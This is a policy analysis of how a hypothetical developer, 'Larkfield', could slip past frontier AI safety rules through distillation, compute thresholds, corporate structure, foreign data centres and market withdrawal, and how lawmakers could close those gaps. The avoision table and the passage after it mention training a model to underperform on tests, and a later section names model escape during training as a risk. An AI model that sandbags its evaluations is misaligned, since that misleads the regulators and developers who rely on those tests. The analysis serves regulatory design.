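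Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose Larkfield trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and keeps it in-house. It then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate answers from that model and 6 × 10^24 to train a small model on them. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because the compute used to generate the answers counts if Larkfield keeps them private, but the compute used to train the large model does not. The small model therefore stays below the 10^25 threshold, although its abilities come from a model trained with five times that amount.

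When a small model is distilled from a large one, a legislature could add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, at least where the same group trained both. Applied strictly, this rule would cover even a tiny model on a phone. It would be more workable to presume that a distilled model is covered and let the developer show that it has lost the dangerous abilities. The rule would work badly when the large model belongs to a competitor, because the firm that copied it may not know how much compute was used to train it and has a strong incentive to deny using it.

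### Building on someone else's model

Larkfield can avoid most of the cost of pre-training by starting from another company's model. The European Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission considers a change significant if it uses more than one-third as much compute as training the original model did.

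Suppose this time that another company used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, and Larkfield adds 4 × 10^25. That is more than one-third of the original compute, about 2.7 × 10^25, so Larkfield becomes the provider. Because the original model already had systemic risk, Larkfield must also assess and mitigate that risk. If the other company had used 1.2 × 10^26, one-third would be exactly 4 × 10^25. Larkfield would not exceed that, so it would probably have no duties as a provider.

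If Larkfield cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Larkfield plans to use 12 times that amount. This fallback is sensible because a firm that wants the looser limit has to establish the original model's compute.

The one-third test has two gaps. The first arises when the original model is just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Larkfield adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but Larkfield does not normally become the provider because it has added less than one-third. The original company would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the same work itself. The second gap arises when several independent firms modify a model in turn. Three firms could each add 30 per cent, roughly doubling the model's total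 training compute, without any of them becoming its provider.

The Commission could still act in these cases, because one-third is only an indication and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. A small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards, so a safety law should probably test first for a change in risk and use compute as a backstop.

California's wording also has a gap. A frontier developer must have trained a frontier model and must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. If one company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original model and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25, the finished model is above the threshold, but neither company is a frontier developer on a literal reading. A court might avoid that result, particularly if the companies had planned it together. The legislature could avoid it more reliably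 by counting all earlier training of the model, whoever did it, and exempting firms that make only minor changes.

### Splitting the company

California's revenue test counts the combined revenue of the whole corporate group, including parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, so Larkfield gains nothing by moving its researchers into a subsidiary with no sales. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates when it tests revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, but its definition of an affiliate still needs the missing words on direct control.

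California's law adds up a corporate group's revenue but not its compute. Its definition of a large frontier developer mentions affiliates, but its definition of a frontier developer does not. Larkfield could therefore have one subsidiary do the pre-training and another do the reinforcement learning, then argue that neither used 10^26 FLOP. The parent might still count as having "initiated" the training, but no one would need to argue this if the law also added up the whole group's compute.

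Reports in 2026 described listed Chinese firms buying AI services through subsidiaries in Singapore. If a restriction applies to each company separately and depends on where the customer is incorporated, the buyer counts as Singaporean, even if its parent in China pays for the service and uses the results. The firms in these reports were customers, but a developer could use the same structure to avoid a safety law.

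In September 2025, Anthropic tried to close this gap in its own terms of service by barring companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. An ownership test like this is easy to apply, but a parent can avoid it by holding 49 per cent and keeping control by contract. California's test of control is better in that respect, although its definitions do not explain what control means. A safety law should specify that control includes the power to appoint directors, to direct training or to decide who gets the weights.

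Even a good affiliate rule does not cover an independent laboratory that trains a model for Larkfield under contract. The EU deals with this by treating a company as a model's provider if the company has the model developed and puts it on the market under its own name. A rule that applies before training would need similar language to cover whoever commissions and pays for the run.

A developer can also fall below a revenue threshold without restructuring. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company in that position could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still avoid California's heavier duties. It would also fall below the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue threshold, however much it spent on research.

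### How much avoidance has happened

Direct evidence is still limited. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) classify ways of complying with the wording of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", a term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They acknowledge that documented cases under the Act are scarce, and they support most of their hypotheses with examples from other fields.

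| Aim | What people have done | What AI developers might do under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside the law's scope | Google argued in an Illinois privacy case that its conduct took place on remote servers; the court refused to dismiss the case | Put a human or a piece of ordinary software between the AI and its European users |
| Qualify for an exemption | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption | Present commercial development as research, or release a model under a licence that is open in name only |
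| Fall into a lighter category | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck; Volkswagen fitted devices that cut emissions during tests | Distil a model to below 10^25 FLOP, choose unflattering benchmarks, or train a model to underperform in tests |

Staying under a compute threshold belongs in the last row. Engineers have shown that parts of it are technically possible: small distilled models can come close to larger ones on some benchmarks, and researchers have deliberately made models underperform on chosen tests. This doesn't show that any company has used these methods to avoid the Act. Yew and colleagues also suggest that a developer could spread training over many devices and then claim that it could not measure the total. This is one of the more speculative tactics, because they support it with a plausible incentive and a known measurement difficulty.

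The shortage of cases is weak reassurance. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had not begun to apply when Yew and colleagues wrote. Those duties also cost little compared with a frontier training run, whereas a requirement to prove safety could delay a model for months or stop it altogether. Developers would have much more reason to stay just under a threshold that triggered such a requirement.

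### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make most of these counting problems irrelevant by basing coverage on the developer. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered company would have duties covering all its risky activities, whichever model they involved.

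Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank's product can become dangerous overnight because something goes wrong inside the bank, so much financial regulation applies to the institution. An AI company can likewise create risks through poor vetting of staff, a stolen training method, or several small models working together, even if no single model passes a threshold. A threshold based on a company's spending also spares start-ups, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer updates than one based on compute, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology.

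One objection to a spending threshold is that developers would split their spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have tools for this, such as common-control tests in banking and the power to look behind a company to its owners. They also think evasion would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. Their answer is fairly convincing for developers in the United States, but less so for a group whose accounts are abroad, because the regulator may never see who paid for what.

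Spending is also a poor measure for comparing developers across countries. A government could give its developers free data centres or cheap electricity, and their reported spending would fall while their compute stayed the same. Spending figures depend, too, on which costs are included. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research.

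Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about under-inclusion. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, companies well behind the frontier will have them too, and a test designed to spare small companies will miss those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. How soon this matters depends partly on how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones.

An affirmative safety requirement still has to refer to particular models, because a developer has to prove that a particular activity is safe. But company-based and model-based thresholds can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under the law. Alternatively, company-wide spending could determine which developers must deal with the regulator, and those developers could be required to submit a safety case when they start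 a large training run, deploy a model internally or release one.

A definition along these lines might read:

> A covered developer is a person who, together with all persons under common control, trains or plans to train a model using more than [10^26] operations, or spends more than [$1 billion] a year on AI research and development. A model's total includes all earlier training, whoever did it, and the training of any model whose outputs form a substantial part of its training data. A person who only modifies another's model is exempt unless the change significantly increases the model's risk. The regulator may designate other models of similar capability. If a developer withholds its training records, the regulator may presume that its model is covered.

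The last sentence is meant for developers abroad, whose records the regulator cannot seize. It should require some reasonable ground for suspicion, such as strong test results. Otherwise, every small foreign company would have to show the regulator its records.

A regulator that designates a model only after testing the finished version can require a safety case before release, but not before training. The European Commission already asks providers who contest their classification to include forecasts of benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, which predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. A regulator could ask for the same forecasts before any training run planned to finish just below the threshold. The forecasts would sometimes be wrong, so the regulator would still need the power to stop a run if the model turned out more capable than the developer had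 predicted.

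## Covering training runs held in foreign data centres

Training abroad lets Larkfield build a large model openly, whereas staying under a compute threshold means building a smaller model or disguising a large one. Suppose the law requires a safety case before training starts but covers only runs inside the country. Larkfield can then rent a foreign data centre and supervise the run over the internet, without moving its staff, head office or customers.

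A developer that trains a model abroad only has to send the training data out and bring a file of weights back. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about a minute. If a duty depends on where the chips are, a developer can therefore escape it at no cost beyond whatever extra the foreign data centre charges.

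### How portable a large run is

Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that the run achieves 40 per cent of this, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The running time in seconds is then

T = C / (N × 0.4 × 10^15),

where C is the training compute and N is the number of chips. With 100,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

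| Chips | Approximate power | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1 megawatt | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days |

The power figures assume servers like those for Nvidia's H100, which each hold eight chips and draw up to about 10 kilowatts, and they include some allowance for cooling. If chips were twice as fast, half as many would be needed.

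The largest run in the table uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $174 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour. The electricity would cost only about $8 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so Larkfield doesn't need a country with especially cheap power. If a foreign data centre charged 20 per cent more than one at home, Larkfield would pay an extra $35 million. A safety case that delayed a leading model by three months could easily cost more than that.

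Buying the chips is a much larger commitment. At $40,000 each, including a share of the server and network, 100,000 chips cost $4 billion, and they need a site with 150 megawatts of spare power. Few operators keep that many chips idle, so a developer usually has to reserve them long in advance. A law that takes effect with little notice would therefore catch some developers without a foreign site, whereas a two-year delay after passage would give them time to arrange one.

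### Where the capacity is

Several countries outside the United States and China have, or are building, sites of the necessary size. The largest announcements from 2025 include these:

| Country | Project | Planned size |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Cluster in Abu Dhabi that the local company G42 is building for OpenAI | 1 gigawatt, the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Data centre for xAI with the state-backed company Humain | 500 megawatts |
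| Norway | Site near Narvik, announced with OpenAI as a customer | 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 |
| France | Campus near Paris, backed by Mistral, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX | 1.4 gigawatts, opening by 2028 |
| India | Google's site in Visakhapatnam | About 1 gigawatt over five years |

By the estimate above, any of these could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run within about a month if developers finish them as planned. Companies may use them mainly to serve customers, but many of the chips can also train models.

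The projects' backers were looking for electricity, capital and local customers, and OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi cluster four months before California enacted its frontier AI law. The projects therefore aren't evidence of regulatory arbitrage, but they mean that American developers will already have foreign sites if a stricter law is passed.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The best documented case of companies moving only their computation abroad involves export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could not buy the chips but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. Chinese companies have used data centres in the region to train AI models, according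 to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

So developers do train in other countries while their engineers stay at home. It is less clear whether they would do the same in response to a safety law. The Chinese companies went abroad because they could not legally get the best chips at home, while Larkfield would go abroad to avoid a delay or a refusal. If the regulator approved most safety cases quickly, Larkfield would have much less reason to go.

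American officials now dispute whether the rentals were ever legal. A rule of October 2023 required a licence to export chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not mention renting. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, asserted that the 2023 rule had always covered some rentals, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. A safety law can avoid this dispute by explicitly covering rented computing.

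### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia chips and rents them out through data centres in Southeast Asia. Trade records show that it has bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia since March 2023, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. At $40,000 per chip, that would pay for about 100,000 chips, although Megaspeed has divided its equipment among several sites. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was its largest customer, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

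Megaspeed allegedly also passed restricted chips on to China. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation from October 2025 that raised the possibility of both re-export and rental to Chinese companies. The US government has been investigating since 2024 but has not disclosed any charges or established wrongdoing, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion.

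On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them and should expect a refusal. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, re-exported hardware. The prime minister says there is no evidence that any hardware left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

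Two other developments could be mistaken for findings against Megaspeed. Singapore has charged several people and companies in a case involving 917 servers, but Megaspeed isn't among the companies named. According to a congressman cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted in closed testimony on 1 December that some chips had reached China. The report of his testimony doesn't identify who diverted them.

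For a safety law, the rental business matters more than the alleged smuggling, because it would let a developer train abroad without moving any chips. The timing also matters, because the listing came about two years after the US investigation began, which is long enough for 25 consecutive training runs of 29 days.

Megaspeed's finances also show why a regulator has to look beyond shareholdings. Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. But *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent Megaspeed money in 2024 through Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as collateral. A lender with that much security may have considerable influence without owning shares. Apex is now on the Entity List too. Alibaba calls the listing an error and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

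### Making the company answer for runs abroad

The simplest response is to require a safety case before Larkfield, or anyone it controls or hires, trains a covered model anywhere in the world. The home state has a strong legal basis for this requirement because it is regulating its own company.

The regulator can find much of the evidence in its own country. Larkfield will have a contract for the chips, invoices, training code and records of its engineers' access to the foreign cluster. A run of 69 million chip-hours will also appear in some company's accounts as a $174 million item. The regulator can compare these records with what Larkfield reported and question the engineers.

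The regulator cannot inspect the foreign data centre without permission. This is a problem for the part of the safety case on theft of the weights, since Larkfield's own paperwork contains little information about who can walk up to the servers. The law could allow training only in data centres whose operators agree by contract to admit inspectors. If the host government forbids such visits, Larkfield cannot complete its safety case there and has to choose another country.

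This is probably the strongest of the four answers for a country with major developers. It doesn't cover foreign developers, so a country with no frontier companies gains nothing from it. It also gives Larkfield a reason to consider moving the whole company, which is far more disruptive than renting chips abroad.

### Making the data centre check its customers

A regulator can also put duties on whoever supplies the computing power. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe in detail how this might work. They propose that cloud companies and other compute providers take on four roles:

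- **Securing** models and weights against theft
- **Keeping records** of who uses large amounts of compute
- **Verifying** who the customers are and some facts about their work
- **Enforcing** the rules by refusing or cutting off customers who break them

Providers already know what they bill for and can see basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and to measure the compute. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to establish what data the model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. "Confidential computing", in which protected hardware processes data that the provider cannot read, might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest.

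A provider could check that a safety case exists but not judge whether it is any good. The regulator would keep a register of approved runs, and providers would consult it before renting anyone a large cluster. About 32,000 chips can reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a rule might start with clusters of that size. Heim and colleagues would also cover companies that own their data centres, since otherwise a developer could avoid the checks by calling its computing internal.

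In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if it had remained in force, it would not have covered Larkfield, because the customer checks applied only to foreigners. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic customers.

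Duties on cloud providers cover foreign sites only if the regulating country has some power over the operator. The US government can give Microsoft, Amazon and Google orders about their data centres abroad, subject to local law. It has much less power over a company like Megaspeed, and a small country has little power over any of these companies. Heim and colleagues say that success depends on several countries adopting the duties, because AI development could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. They also warn that the duties might make it harder for American providers to win foreign customers, especially governments.

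### Following the chips

Unlike most countries, the United States can apply its export law to many advanced chips outside its borders, including chips made abroad with American technology. An interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 uses this power to restrict the renting of such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions.

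The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from certain other countries, including Russia and Iran, and to foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip capability, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than a decade on a cluster of that size, so the rule covers clusters far too small for frontier training.

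The licensing requirement applies to later changes of use, which would be a useful feature in a safety law. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the change needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original import. Operators that already provide significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

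According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires a supplier to obtain details of a data centre's customer checks, and presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use if the data centre can't or won't provide enough. The rule covers indirect access too, for example where a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company. A safety law could use the same language to cover contractors.

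But the rule would not affect Larkfield, assuming Larkfield is American. BIS considers the customer's nationality, not the safety of its model. The rule also introduces a licence requirement for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with an American parent company if the supplier files monthly reports. Larkfield could fill a Malaysian data centre with chips under that exemption. To enforce a safety requirement, BIS would have to add a condition to its licences and exemptions that bars operators from hosting a run above the threshold without proof that a regulator has approved it.

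BIS may also lack the authority to regulate renting at all. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this power, but Congress has not passed it. A data centre could cite both facts in challenging the rule. A safety condition would be even more vulnerable to challenge, because it would use an export law to regulate how companies develop AI.

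Enforcement depends partly on the host country. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. Its police nevertheless joined American officials in inspecting Megaspeed in June 2025. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to re-export advanced American AI chips. The United States may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

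Chip controls will become less effective if other countries can make good enough chips. According to The Business Times, the strongest remaining argument against tighter controls is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. An American licensing condition would have less effect on a data centre full of Huawei chips.

### The diffusion rule and the current bills

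The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further by also limiting how much computing power American companies could place abroad. A large American operator that wanted the rule's most generous standing permission would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could have placed no more than a quarter outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group.

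These limits would not have stopped Larkfield. If it had the equivalent of a million H100s, it could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia and finished a run of 10^26 FLOP there in about 41 days. In Norway, which was among the close allies, it could have used several times as many. A limit on a company's share of capacity serves the rule's purpose of keeping most of the world's AI computing in friendly countries, but a safety law needs a limit on individual runs.

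Another part of the diffusion rule, closer to what a safety regulator would want, controlled the weights of the most capable closed models and extended that control to some weights that developers produced abroad with American chips. The legal theory was that such weights were a direct product of American technology. Under the same theory, Congress could require a safety case for a model because of the chips that trained it, wherever the developer was. No court ever tested the theory. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, including the control on weights.

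Congress is considering four main bills on chips. As Lau and colleagues report, supporters hope to attach them to the annual defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Use to a safety regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled chips | Would settle much of the doubt about authority over renting |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to have a security mechanism that helps detect diversion | Could reveal large clusters, but not what they are training |
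| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress more say over chip exports; the latest version bans sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them | Little, because it concerns China |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | Indirect, by slowing the growth of chip supplies outside American control |

None of these bills makes access to chips depend on proof that a model is safe. Congress had not passed any of them by 3 December 2026. One advocate, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of them would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

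The details of the Chip Security Act matter for finding foreign clusters. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's version allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrived. Audits are also only one of several mechanisms the Commerce Department could choose from, and it would have up to a year to impose one. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection that predictable audits would give operators advance warning is sound.

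### Asking for the records at release

A country that has no control over the developer, the cloud company or the chips can still demand records before the developer sells a model there. These can cover where the model was trained, on how many chips and for how long, who had access to the weights, and what tests the developer ran during training. The EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document training compute and time, but not to prove that the training was safe.

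Records that a developer writes after the run are weak evidence, because Larkfield would know by then which tests had gone badly and could leave them out. The law could require it to send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs every day during training. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any later change to the file produces a different code. The regulator would learn nothing about the model from the fingerprints, but Larkfield could not rewrite the logs afterwards without getting caught. It could still put false information in the logs when it first wrote them.

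A duty that applies at release also comes too late to prevent problems during training, such as theft of the weights or the model's escape. To influence training, the law has to make approval at release depend on what the developer did beforehand. The regulator could refuse to consider any model whose developer had not filed a safety case before the run. That would be harsh on a foreign company that decided to enter the market only later, so such companies would need an alternative, perhaps a longer and more expensive review. The rule would also not affect a developer that never meant to release the model in that country.

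### Runs spread over many sites

Larkfield could use 100,000 chips spread across several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres. In ordinary training the chips exchange updates at every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the sites then combine their changes. If Larkfield's sites exchanged 800 gigabytes once an hour over 100-gigabit-per-second links, the chips would lose only a few per cent of their time, even if they sat idle during each exchange.

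Splitting a training run is easier across ten large sites than across hundreds of small ones, because each site has to hold a full copy of the model and do a useful amount of training between exchanges. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across three continents on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 1/1,700 of the American threshold. Methods may have improved in the two years since, so drafters should not assume the gap is still that large.

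Spreading a training run across several sites does little to weaken a duty on the company, since the law counts Larkfield's total compute wherever the chips are. It may even make the safety case harder to write, because with ten sites Larkfield would have to show that ten copies of the weights are each secure.

Splitting a training run among several providers weakens cloud reporting duties the most. If Larkfield rents 10,000 chips from each of ten providers, no provider reaches the 32,000-chip trigger for reporting, and each sees a run of only 10^25 FLOP. To detect the full run, the regulator would have to collect reports on much smaller rentals and add them up by customer. Even then, if half of the providers are in countries that don't report, it may never see a total above the threshold.

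The American export rule deals with this by adding up "linked data centers", including those linked only digitally. But a supplier needs a licence only if it knows of the forbidden use. Suppose a Chinese company rents 625 chips from each of four unrelated operators. Each rental is below the limit of 750, yet together the 2,500 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 116 days. The shared training run probably makes the four sites linked, but a company that sells chips to one of them might be unable to find out about the other three.

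If the duty applies at release, a developer may leave a data centre out of its records. The regulator can test for this by comparing the computing shown on the invoices with the amount needed to train the model. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 42 trillion tokens should have used about 10^26 FLOP. If the invoices cover only half of that, either the records omit some chips or the calculation is wrong. The test works only if the developer reports the number of tokens honestly, because the regulator can count the parameters in a finished model but cannot determine from it how much text was used in training.

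## Making market access depend on compliance

A country can go further than demanding records and make sales depend on compliance. Under this market-access condition, developers may offer a model there only if they meet the law's duties, wherever they trained it. They can also choose not to enter that market.

### Comply or withdraw

Suppose Larkfield has moved its head office, staff and training abroad. It gains from complying if

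π + V > C + D,

where π is the profit a new model would earn in the country, V is the further value of staying in the market, C is the cost of proving the model safe, and D is the profit lost to delay. V includes keeping customers who might not come back, and denying them to competitors.

The figures below are invented. In this example, a model earns money for one year, the regulator's review takes three months, and Larkfield would earn $12 billion worldwide.

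| Case | π + V | C + D | Larkfield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large market, delay only there | $3 billion + $1 billion | $100 million + $750 million | Comply |
| Small market, delay only there | $60 million + $20 million | $100 million + $15 million | Withdraw |
| Small market that accepts another country's safety case | $60 million + $20 million | $10 million + $15 million | Comply |
| Large market, delay worldwide | $3 billion + $1 billion | $100 million + $3 billion | Comply, narrowly |

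The small market loses Larkfield because a safety case costs about the same however many customers it lets the company reach. A small country can avoid this by accepting a safety case that Larkfield has already written for a bigger country. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, warns that companies may leave the UK if it imposes requirements they do not already meet, and recommends aligning with the EU's rules for the most powerful systems.

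The last row applies if the law requires approval before training starts, because the review then delays the launch in every country. A fourth month of review would raise the cost to $4.1 billion, and Larkfield would leave. If the law requires approval only before release, Larkfield can launch in other countries while it waits.

Larkfield also has to consider that the regulator may refuse approval. In the first row, approval is worth $3.25 billion after the delay, so spending $100 million on an application makes sense even with a one-in-ten chance of success. The risk of refusal would therefore probably not deter many developers from applying in a large market.

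A more likely response is partial withdrawal. Suppose last year's model, which the regulator has already approved, would earn 60 per cent as much as the new one in every country. Launching the new model in the large market would then add only $1.2 billion. Delaying it worldwide by three months would also cost only $1.2 billion, because Larkfield can sell the old model in the meantime. The safety case costs another $100 million, so Larkfield does better to keep selling the old model in the large market and launch the new one elsewhere.

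### Why the kind of duty matters

A developer that stays in the regulated market can sell the compliant version everywhere or maintain two versions. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) compares the costs of these options. The developer has already paid the fixed costs of compliance, so it will sell one version worldwide if doing so reduces its profit elsewhere by less than the cost of maintaining a second version.

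If a law requires a label on AI-generated images or a filter that blocks certain requests, Larkfield can make a second version for almost nothing, because the app can check which country the user is in. But if the law affects how Larkfield trains the model, a second version requires a second training run, which costs about $174 million in compute rental for 10^26 FLOP. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" and expect EU rules to spread furthest where compliance would require it.

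Duties on the company are also hard to confine to one market. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk. Larkfield could hardly appoint separate people to own the risk from the European and American copies of its weights.

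Likewise, if a safety case covers training and Larkfield adds tests or slows a run to satisfy one regulator, customers in every country get the resulting model. But this works only if Larkfield decides to comply, because it can still sell the model elsewhere if the regulator rejects the safety case.

### The Brussels Effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in countries that do not require it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules.

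Building on Bradford's work, they give five conditions that favour a de facto effect:

- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve it.
- EU rules are stricter than others in at least some respects.
- EU regulators can write workable rules and enforce them.
- Buyers and sellers do not respond to the rules by leaving.
- Separate versions cost more than a single compliant one.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the standard example. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58 per cent of popular websites gave Americans the GDPR's rights both to delete their data and to take it elsewhere.

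They made their predictions in August 2022, before ChatGPT and two years before the AI Act became law. They were most confident about high-risk products such as medical devices, but those predictions have not yet been tested. In May 2026 EU negotiators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 because the technical standards were not ready, according to the newsletter AI Central.

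For foundation models, the large models that companies build products on, Siegmann and Anderljung expected some de facto effect if the final Act covered them and if compliance required changes early in training. The Act does cover them, but there is no clear public case of a developer changing how it trains a model worldwide because of the Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that developers' privacy policies still follow GDPR terminology, while the AI Act has left "only faint traces". Of the developers studied, only the French company Mistral referred to the Act. But privacy policies are a poor place to look for the effects of a safety law, and the Act's duties for these models had applied for only a few months.

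The evidence for a de jure effect is also mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that EU rules might spread to American states, especially California, but were much less likely to reach federal law. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted safety-framework duties that resemble the EU's, while Congress has passed nothing similar. But CSIS describes the states as trying a variety of approaches. The large American developers had also written safety frameworks before the Code existed, so the states may have borrowed from the companies as much as from the EU.

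### Products withheld from Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best record of how developers respond. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

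GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law on using personal data in training. It relied on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame regulators when its product isn't ready. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its data end before the Commission could impose fines.

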